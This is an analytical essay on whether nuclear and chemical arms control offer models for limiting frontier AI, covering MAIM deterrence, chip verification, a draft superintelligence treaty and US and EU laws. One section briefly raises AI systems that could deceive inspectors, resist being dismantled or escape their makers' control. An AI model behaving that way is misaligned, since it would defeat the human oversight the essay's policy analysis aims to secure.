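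The project abruptly moved its forecast earlier and now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, so a better estimate could make the date later again. But forecasts can also be too late, as when American analysts expected a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, about four years after the Soviets tested one.

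Rehman gives a different reason for calm. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AI may spread slowly through the economy, and he adds that a country's ability to absorb a technology has often mattered more than inventing it. His argument is convincing for hospitals and factories, but less so for cyberattacks or companies using AI to automate their own research.

Nuclear diplomacy didn't always take decades. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the test ban in about ten days, though only after years of earlier talks. The pace of AI is a strong argument against any plan that needs 23 years, and it weakens the case for detailed laws that could be out of date before they take effect. It also makes inaction riskier, since a government that starts late has fewer chances to correct its mistakes. It most strengthens the case for measures that governments can adopt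 within months, such as a temporary limit or an agreed procedure for accidents.

### If one side could win

Under mutual assured destruction, two countries deter each other from a nuclear attack because each would have enough weapons left afterward to devastate the other. This gave the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to accept some limits. A country with a large enough lead in AI might no longer have that reason.

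AI could shift the cost advantage in missile defence from the attacker to the defender. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that the defender must now spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on attack. If each missile costs $1 million, an attacker can build 1,000 of them for $1 billion, and stopping them costs about $10 billion. If AI did most of the design and production work and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, stopping the same missiles would cost $100 million, assuming every interceptor hit its target.

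The example assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival less than a year behind would soon cut its own costs, perhaps before the leader had built enough interceptors to feel safe. Rehman also expects AI to help countries both hide weapons and find them. It might track submarines by tiny disturbances in the water, but it could also control decoys that imitate a submarine. He concludes that a decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise. But a government that only suspects its rival has such a lead may still act rashly.

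*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restore the balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that built superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it and might dominate everyone if it did not, so its rivals would have reason to stop the project either way. They could secretly corrupt its training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every government knew this, none would make an open bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the world is already close to this situation and want to make it more stable, for example by having governments state clearly what would provoke an attack.

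Despite its name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, before its rival finishes building an advanced AI system. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor is a closer but discouraging parallel. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the raid pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme.

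States would also have to see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making a bid in any year, spies notice 80% of real bids, and they raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, the spies would notice 16 of 20 real bids and raise 49 false alarms. About three in four alarms would be false, and any false alarm might lead to an attack on a country that had made no bid.

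Saboteurs would have to be able to stop the project as well as see it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that AI projects would therefore need to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet insecure enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies another assumption, that interrupting the work at some visible stage would prevent AI smarter than humans. That assumption would fail if researchers found a method that needed only a small data centre. Davidson's doubt that anyone would carry out the threats in Plan A also applies here.

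Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive one. It expects norms to adapt, as they did to mutual assured destruction, which would once have sounded absurd. They may, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the deterrent works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who hadn't heard of the threat, or didn't take it seriously, could start a war by approving a training run. The paper still doesn't reject deterrence, because a race to superintelligence could also lead to war.

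Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more persuasive as a warning than as a policy. A frightened government might consider sabotage even if no country had adopted MAIM, so doing nothing may still lead to attacks on data centres. An agreement would be safer than relying on threats of sabotage, but the leading country has less reason to sign one than either superpower had to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Without mutual vulnerability, inaction looks more dangerous and agreement looks harder to reach than they did with nuclear weapons.

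### A machine with aims

A bomb may explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but it has no goals and can't deceive an inspector or resist being dismantled. Rehman writes that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Even the automatic doomsday device that people feared during the Cold War was crude by comparison.

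Panda attributes the Cuban missile crisis and other frightening moments mainly to organisational failures, including misperception, poor communication and bad incentives, rather than to the bomb itself. An AI company that cuts corners on testing to beat a competitor could repeat those failures whatever its models were like. AI companies could copy some nuclear safeguards, such as the American programme that checks the reliability of everyone who works with nuclear weapons. But that programme was not designed for a weapon that could mislead the staff, as an AI system might.

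How much this difference matters depends on whether AI systems come to pursue aims of their own over long periods. Even a system with a narrow aim can do damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The risk of losing control also changes what a country gains by cheating. A country that breaks a nuclear treaty gets a weapon it can use, while one that breaks a limit on superintelligence might get a system that harms it as much as its enemies. Rivals who both believed this would have a stronger common interest in a limit than Washington and Moscow had in capping their arsenals. But if a government values winning the race at 10 and losing control at -100, racing has a positive expected value whenever the chance of losing control is below about 9%. Such a government would race if it put the chance at 5%, but would want a treaty if it put the chance at 20%. Better evidence about the danger could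 therefore do more to bring about an agreement than any clause borrowed from an earlier treaty.

If AI can escape control, the case for limits doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Someone who thinks escape is very unlikely will see AI as an ordinary technology with dangerous users and find the nuclear comparison exaggerated.

### What an analogy can prove

An argument from analogy is strong only if the known similarities between two things are relevant to the predicted one. AI and nuclear weapons both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian uses, and might kill enormous numbers of people. But these similarities don't explain why nuclear controls worked as well as they did. Scarce material, alliances and a widely understood danger explain more of it, and AI is least like nuclear weapons in those respects.

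The test ban of 1963 and the missile caps of 1972 are counterexamples to the claim that rival powers never limit a technology they both value. But they can't show that the United States and China would agree to limit AI.

Hatz looked at what scholars actually do with the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining nuclear history or theory in enough depth, and those that made no recommendations about AI. The 43 that remained fall into four areas:

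| Problem area | What scholars take from the nuclear case |
|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | How scientists and governments handled secrecy and the first plans for control |
| International security | Whether ideas such as deterrence and arms races fit rivalry over AI |
| International institutions | Whether anything like the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty could work |
| Domestic safety rules | How regulators, liability laws and accident reports make dangerous industries safer |

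Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. It supplies concepts. For example, Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined theories of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Nuclear history also supplies warnings, such as the Baruch Plan's failure, which suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that locks in the leader's advantage. And it makes bold options easier to discuss. A proposal for international control of compute has a precedent, though a failed one, because governments once seriously considered handing the world's uranium to an international authority.

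A sceptic might reply that on this view the comparison can't fail, because scholars borrow a policy if AI resembles nuclear weapons and record a warning if it doesn't. How Hatz selected studies also makes a favourable result more likely. A scholar who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would be unlikely to write a study drawing lessons from it, and a short dismissal might not have examined a nuclear case closely enough to be included. Hatz cites critics, including some in newspapers and magazines, but her sample can't show how often people tried the comparison and learned nothing from it.

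Almost any history could give somebody an idea, so the usefulness of the nuclear comparison has to be judged against that of other comparisons. Horowitz and Kahn point out that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" is time not spent on better institutional models, such as the bodies that coordinate aviation and telecommunications. Some supposed nuclear lessons also need no nuclear history, since anyone who looks at a data centre can see that chips are easier to count than lines of code. Other lessons would be hard to reach without it, such as the fact that so many countries would join a treaty that let five others keep nuclear weapons.

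An argument that uses the nuclear comparison to support a particular policy can be wrong, and we can test it by identifying the feature that made a nuclear control work and checking whether AI has it. Safeguards work because inspectors can measure nuclear material and nobody can copy it. AI chips share those features to some extent, but published model weights don't. The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted members because most countries were safer without the bomb if their neighbours also went without. That isn't true of ordinary AI models, which a country may want whatever its neighbours do. It could be true of a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control, and in that case the treaty is a better guide than most of its critics allow.

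## Whether limits on AI could be checked

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests, but they couldn't agree on how often foreign inspectors could visit. Seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so sometimes only a visit could settle which it was. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered at most three visits a year. Washington wanted seven, down from 20 in 1960, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*. Khrushchev said more than three would amount to spying, while American officials disagreed about how many they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. That July he withdrew the offer. The negotiators then settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

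Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*; no seismologist had worked out either one.

Governments that want to limit AI by agreement face the same difficulty. If neither side can check on the other, one could keep to the limits while the other secretly breaks them, so a cautious government won't sign. Agreed limits would then not be a real alternative to doing nothing, although a country could still pass laws for its own companies.

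### Why inspectors are unwelcome

A country that admits inspectors can prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the inspectors may also learn where its defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a formal model of this problem. In their model, inspectors have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, and sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions.

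Suppose a country would gain 50 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if its rival found out. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above about 71%. Satellites alone give a 40% chance, and each yearly inspection adds five percentage points, so deterring cheating takes seven inspections. But each inspection also reveals secrets worth 4 to the inspecting country, which values the agreement at 22. After six inspections the secrets are worth 24, so the inspecting country would do better to break the agreement and use them.

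| Situation | Inspections needed | Inspections the host can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 7 | 5 | No |
| Better satellites give a 55% chance of detection | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Each inspection reveals half as much | 7 | 11 | Yes |

Both remedies worked in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the 1972 caps, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the other missiles.

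Iraq had no such remedy. In the 1990s inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while Washington was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, though he no longer had any.

These cases fit the theory well, although a government that simply dislikes an agreement can also claim that inspections would expose its secrets. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that one side can compensate the other for giving up an advantage, which is doubtful if the advantage is superintelligence.

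Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to researchers at Uppsala University (2026). But few governments would give up something as valuable as frontier AI on trust.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is a good point of control because outsiders can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, inspectors can count it, and very few companies make it. The comparison with fissile material is closer on some points than on others:

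| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Uranium ore is common, but few countries can enrich it | One company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and three make the fast memory they need |
| Visibility | A country can hide an enrichment plant underground | Large data centres need conspicuous cooling equipment, but small ones don't |
| Power use | A small centrifuge plant needs little electricity | 10,000 leading chips draw about 10 megawatts |
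| Detection up close | Instruments can measure its radiation | Nothing on the outside of a chip shows what it is calculating |
| Reuse | Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes further processing | The same chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work almost at once |
| Copying | Nobody can copy it | Nobody can copy a chip, but anyone can copy the weights it produces |

Chips are therefore easier to count than to supervise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could track new chips from the factory, because so few factories make them. They also think inspectors could control any data centre they knew about, if necessary by cutting its power. Hidden data centres are a much harder problem.

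Researchers often measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site as powerful as 10,000 H100s has cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building, and satellites can usually spot them. The cooling equipment at a 1,000-H100 site resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-H100 site fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Electricity records don't reliably identify the missed sites, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

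Sales records help more. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips. They can't rule out that a determined government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also note that their 10,000-chip limit for satellites rests on one analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

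The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development could be about as manageable as checking those agreements, as long as it continues to need thousands of specialised chips. The preparation includes ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that governments could quickly extend.

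Inspectors who know where the chips are might be able to confirm that nobody is training a new model, but they couldn't rule out copies of existing ones. Since downloadable models are only months behind the best public ones, a limit on training would leave very capable systems in circulation.

### A draft treaty

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

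| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ calculations | Forbidden |
| Any other training with more than 10²² calculations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

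The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ calculations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the ban would start at about a hundredth of that. Within 120 days, each country would have to give a joint technical body a register of its clusters, listing each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. The country would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could demand to see suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country.

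Twenty visits is far more than the seven the United States wanted in 1963, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve each one. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but a government with something to hide might still refuse rather than let inspectors find it.

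Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that many would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ in about 28 hours, and a container with 100 would do so in under four months. Satellites alone couldn't enforce such a low limit, so the treaty also relies on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, to whom it offers asylum. A looser limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to check, since the container would need 32 years to reach it and the larger site about four months, but it would permit more dangerous models.

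The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods could produce stronger models without more chips. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Specialised work, such as research on medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. But they accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

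Scher and colleagues, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over computing and research. If sanctions failed to stop a violator, the treaty would permit sabotage and even military strikes. They also concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They think racing to superintelligence is worse, but that argument is strong only for readers who share their estimate of the danger.

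Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing AIs didn't obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption may already be out of date. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, inspectors would also have to check what finished models were being used for. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

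### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, considers a much more modest agreement. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size before it began and let the other monitor it, but the agreement would set no cap on AI. Companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint office would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match. Each country would get warning of what the other was building. This should appeal to them if neither expects a small lead to last, but a country that hopes for a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

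Even this agreement could be hard to verify. Suppose the office receives only each data centre's total computing time for the month. It can't tell one huge undeclared run from thousands of small jobs, so it asks for hourly records. Those would show the difference, but they would also reveal how often the company experiments, when its equipment fails and perhaps which sites work for the military. The host government therefore withholds some records, and the other side becomes more suspicious.

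Better AI could help the office find violations in incomplete records. But the same AI could also extract more secrets from those records, and a future system might extract more again if they are stored. This gives the host a reason to share even less. Daley's main claim is that improving one part of verification can worsen another in this way.

Domestic opponents can make it harder to agree on verification. In the test-ban debate, some warned that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of the treaty stressed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible. To satisfy them, negotiators would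 have to demand more intrusive inspections, which the other country would have more reason to refuse.

Daley doesn't show how strong these effects would be. The missile-factory sensor is a good counterexample, since it reassured one side without exposing much of the other. He wants AI monitoring to work in a similar way, with the inspected country able to check exactly what inspectors collected and kept. Early engineering work on this includes *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. This method would provide evidence about declared chips but wouldn't help find undeclared ones.

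Daley also wants scientists from both countries to test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for the broader test ban of 1996, but it took them two decades.

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, object that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology. But Daley's agreement only has to give warning of large training runs, so it doesn't need to measure danger precisely.

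### Thresholds that go out of date

Better training methods would weaken any compute threshold, as they could weaken the European Union's. Estimates of how quickly this would happen differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60.

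The size of site that inspectors must be able to find shrinks at the same rate. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10,000 chips running for four months. The table shows how long it would be before 100 chips, or one container, could do the same work in the same time:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a container is enough |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
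| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

The treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research largely for this reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that experts regularly lower the threshold, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. That would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would still have to find smaller and smaller sites.

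Past trends may exaggerate the problem if a treaty also stops training runs from growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that most improvements so far have helped large training runs much more than small ones, so progress might stall if developers couldn't use more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly finds that advances in the best models have come mainly from more compute. But it also finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. A cap on compute might therefore delay new abilities for a long time while known ones, including dangerous ones, came to need much less compute.

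Developers could also spread training across many places. A hundred containers could together hold 10,000 chips, with none of the large cooling equipment that analysts look for in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become easier with methods that need less communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs for recognising AI training become less accurate when the work is split among cloud companies. Spreading out would hide a secret project from satellites more than from informers, because the project would still need to buy the chips, connect the sites and keep everyone involved quiet.

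A limit that inspectors can check may still fail if nobody has time to respond to a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose supply of chips keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, its larger supply of chips would let it catch up in less than six months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and after about 19 months that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

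Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Gan takes several of his figures from that plan's authors and assumes others, so his dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. But his reasoning supports Davidson's worry about chips accumulating during a pause. It also suggests limiting the production of chips as well as their use, which the treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

Governments can begin some of the work of verification before they agree on any limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods that a later treaty would need. For example, a server in a known place could send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. An exporting country could require such checks without China's consent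 and without restricting what anyone trains. If governments put this off, companies will go on selling chips that inspectors may later have to find without a register of where they are.

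## How far arms control and national law bind private developers

Governments sign arms control treaties, but private companies own most of the chips that AI inspectors would have to count. A treaty can't fine a company or imprison its directors, because it binds only the states that join. It reaches a company in several steps:

1. A government promises other governments that nobody on its territory will do certain things, such as make nerve gas.
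2. Its legislature passes a law forbidding them.
3. An agency writes detailed rules, issues licences and makes companies declare what they own and produce.
4. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find.
5. Prosecutors take violators to court.

A country can join a treaty without passing the laws that would bind its companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can't enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. If a president signed an AI treaty with China and the Senate approved it, American developers might still be free to ignore it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, requires even less of companies. Each member may apply the convention's rules to private firms or address the risks from those firms in some other way, and no member has to apply it to national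 security.

Governments can also legislate without a treaty. The United States did this with atomic energy, more than 20 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### From state ownership to licences

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian commission owned all the fissile material in the United States and nearly every plant that could make it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Private companies took part only as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium works at Hanford but couldn't build its own reactor or sell what Hanford produced.

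The US government would face a larger obstacle if it tried to take over frontier AI in the same way. In 1946 Congress was keeping an industry that taxpayers had already paid for, but seizing OpenAI would require compensating its private investors, at enormous expense.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, although the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. An applicant had to satisfy the Atomic Energy Commission that a reactor would be safe before building it and again before running it. The commission was also supposed to promote nuclear power, and critics thought this made it a lenient regulator. In 1974 Congress split it and gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Licensing also helps international inspectors, because the new commission's rules require any civilian plant selected by the IAEA to admit them.

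Companies still hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. That year's Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government money and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at $560 million. In the study's worst case, that would have covered at most 8% of the property damage, and only if none of it went to compensate for deaths and injuries.

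Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors now contribute up to about $16 billion in total. The pool gives each company a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar arrangement might suit frontier developers, who could share the cost of a cyberattack by one company's AI agents. Like Aguirre's liability rule, such a pool would do little to prevent the worst catastrophes.

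American law also treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1979 the government used this rule to try to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and factory visits, without seeing any secret documents. A federal judge blocked the article in March, but in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter describing much the same design. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the secrecy rule was constitutional.

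A court order forbidding a company to publish model weights would be just as powerless once somebody else had posted them. An earlier order would be more likely to work, because nobody can reconstruct a frontier model's weights from library books and interviews. A rival would need thousands of chips to train a similar model, and there are few such rivals to watch.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

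The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best evidence that a treaty can constrain private companies. Its 193 members have promised never to make chemical weapons, and each must make it a crime for its own people to do so.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A company that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare the plant to its government, which informs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For a laboratory doing medical research with a nerve agent such as sarin, the threshold is 100 grams.

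Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors made 241 visits. At that rate the average site would be inspected about once in 20 years, although inspectors visit riskier plants much more often. A member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

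American chemical companies helped design this system. They let officials rehearse inspections in their plants, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. Members have to restrict trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, and the companies' trade association warned that staying out could cost American firms $600 million a year in sales.

Congress weakened the convention in the law that implemented it. The president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors can't send samples to laboratories abroad. If a company won't admit them, the government has to get a warrant. Inspectors of American data centres would probably need warrants too, since the Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches.

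Governments have been the most serious violators of the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin and chlorine on a Syrian town in 2017, four years after the country joined. No large chemical company has done anything comparable. This suggests that private firms can be easier to control than states, but the chemical companies gave up little because they had no wish to sell nerve gas. A limit on superintelligence would forbid frontier AI developers to build the product that several of them were founded to build.

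### Why drug companies refused

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began work on a protocol under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept routine visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

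PhRMA, the trade association of American drug companies, opposed the routine visits. Its members feared that inspectors would learn about drugs still in development, and that an innocent vaccine plant might look suspicious. In July 2001 the American government rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the draft would fail to catch cheats while exposing the country's biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

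Industry was only one cause. The Pentagon had secrets to protect, the Bush administration distrusted many international agreements, and several developing countries were using the talks to attack Western export controls. But the drug companies had much less reason to compromise than the chemical companies had. They faced no comparable loss of exports if the protocol failed, and they could lose more from a visit, because anyone who left with a trace of a valuable microbe could grow more of it, just as a thief can copy model weights.

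Frontier developers would therefore probably resist foreign inspectors, as the drug companies did, unless the inspectors could confirm what they needed without seeing the model weights. Governments could also copy the chemical treaty's trade rule. If only companies that accepted inspection could buy the best chips, the developers might themselves lobby for inspections.

### Khan's suppliers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch engineering company in the 1970s. He used them to help Pakistan build its bomb, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network relied on middlemen and ordinary engineering firms in countries including Switzerland, South Africa and Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts.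 The Malaysian firm that made them said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared the firm.

The people involved rarely faced serious punishment. A Dutch court convicted Khan in 1983 for trying to obtain secrets, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons. Pakistan's president pardoned him in 2004, the day after he confessed on television. One of his suppliers in South Africa pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence.

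UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every country to stop private individuals and groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. Treaties bind only the states that choose to join, but the Council can impose duties on all UN members, so the resolution also applied to Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Enforcement is weak because the resolution sets no penalty for a government that does nothing and leaves each country to decide which laws are appropriate.

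The Council could impose a similar duty to guard model weights or control sales of AI chips, which would leave developers and smugglers fewer countries to operate from. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so both would have to agree first. Frontier developers should be easier to find than Khan's suppliers, who were numerous and obscure.

### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

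No treaty limits how capable an AI model may be. The main rules that apply to frontier developers in Europe and the United States are regional or national, and one set is voluntary:

| Rules | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Document each model; for the most powerful, also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a model off the market |
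| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The state's emergency services office receives reports; its attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
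| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to New York's, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State officials, and auditors from 2028 | Civil fines |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Monitor models for dangerous abilities; hire outside auditors; have a board committee oversee the results | Auditors and committees chosen by the companies | None |

The EU AI Act's rules are the strictest and come closest to a binding limit, because a company that hasn't dealt with a model's serious risks may not lawfully sell it in Europe. But no official has to approve a model before its release. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could start imposing fines a year later.

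The state laws mostly require large developers to disclose what they are doing. California makes a company's published safety framework legally binding, but the company may weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. A law of this kind could have made it explain the change but not keep the promise. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the state's law the first in the country to do so.

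American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while 3% of its revenue is $1.5 billion. If obeying a safety rule would delay a release and cost the company $100 million, and it had an even chance of breaking the rule undetected, only a fine of more than $200 million would deter it. Prosecutors can sometimes count many violations, and a company also has to consider its reputation, but a $1 million fine by itself does little to deter a developer this large.

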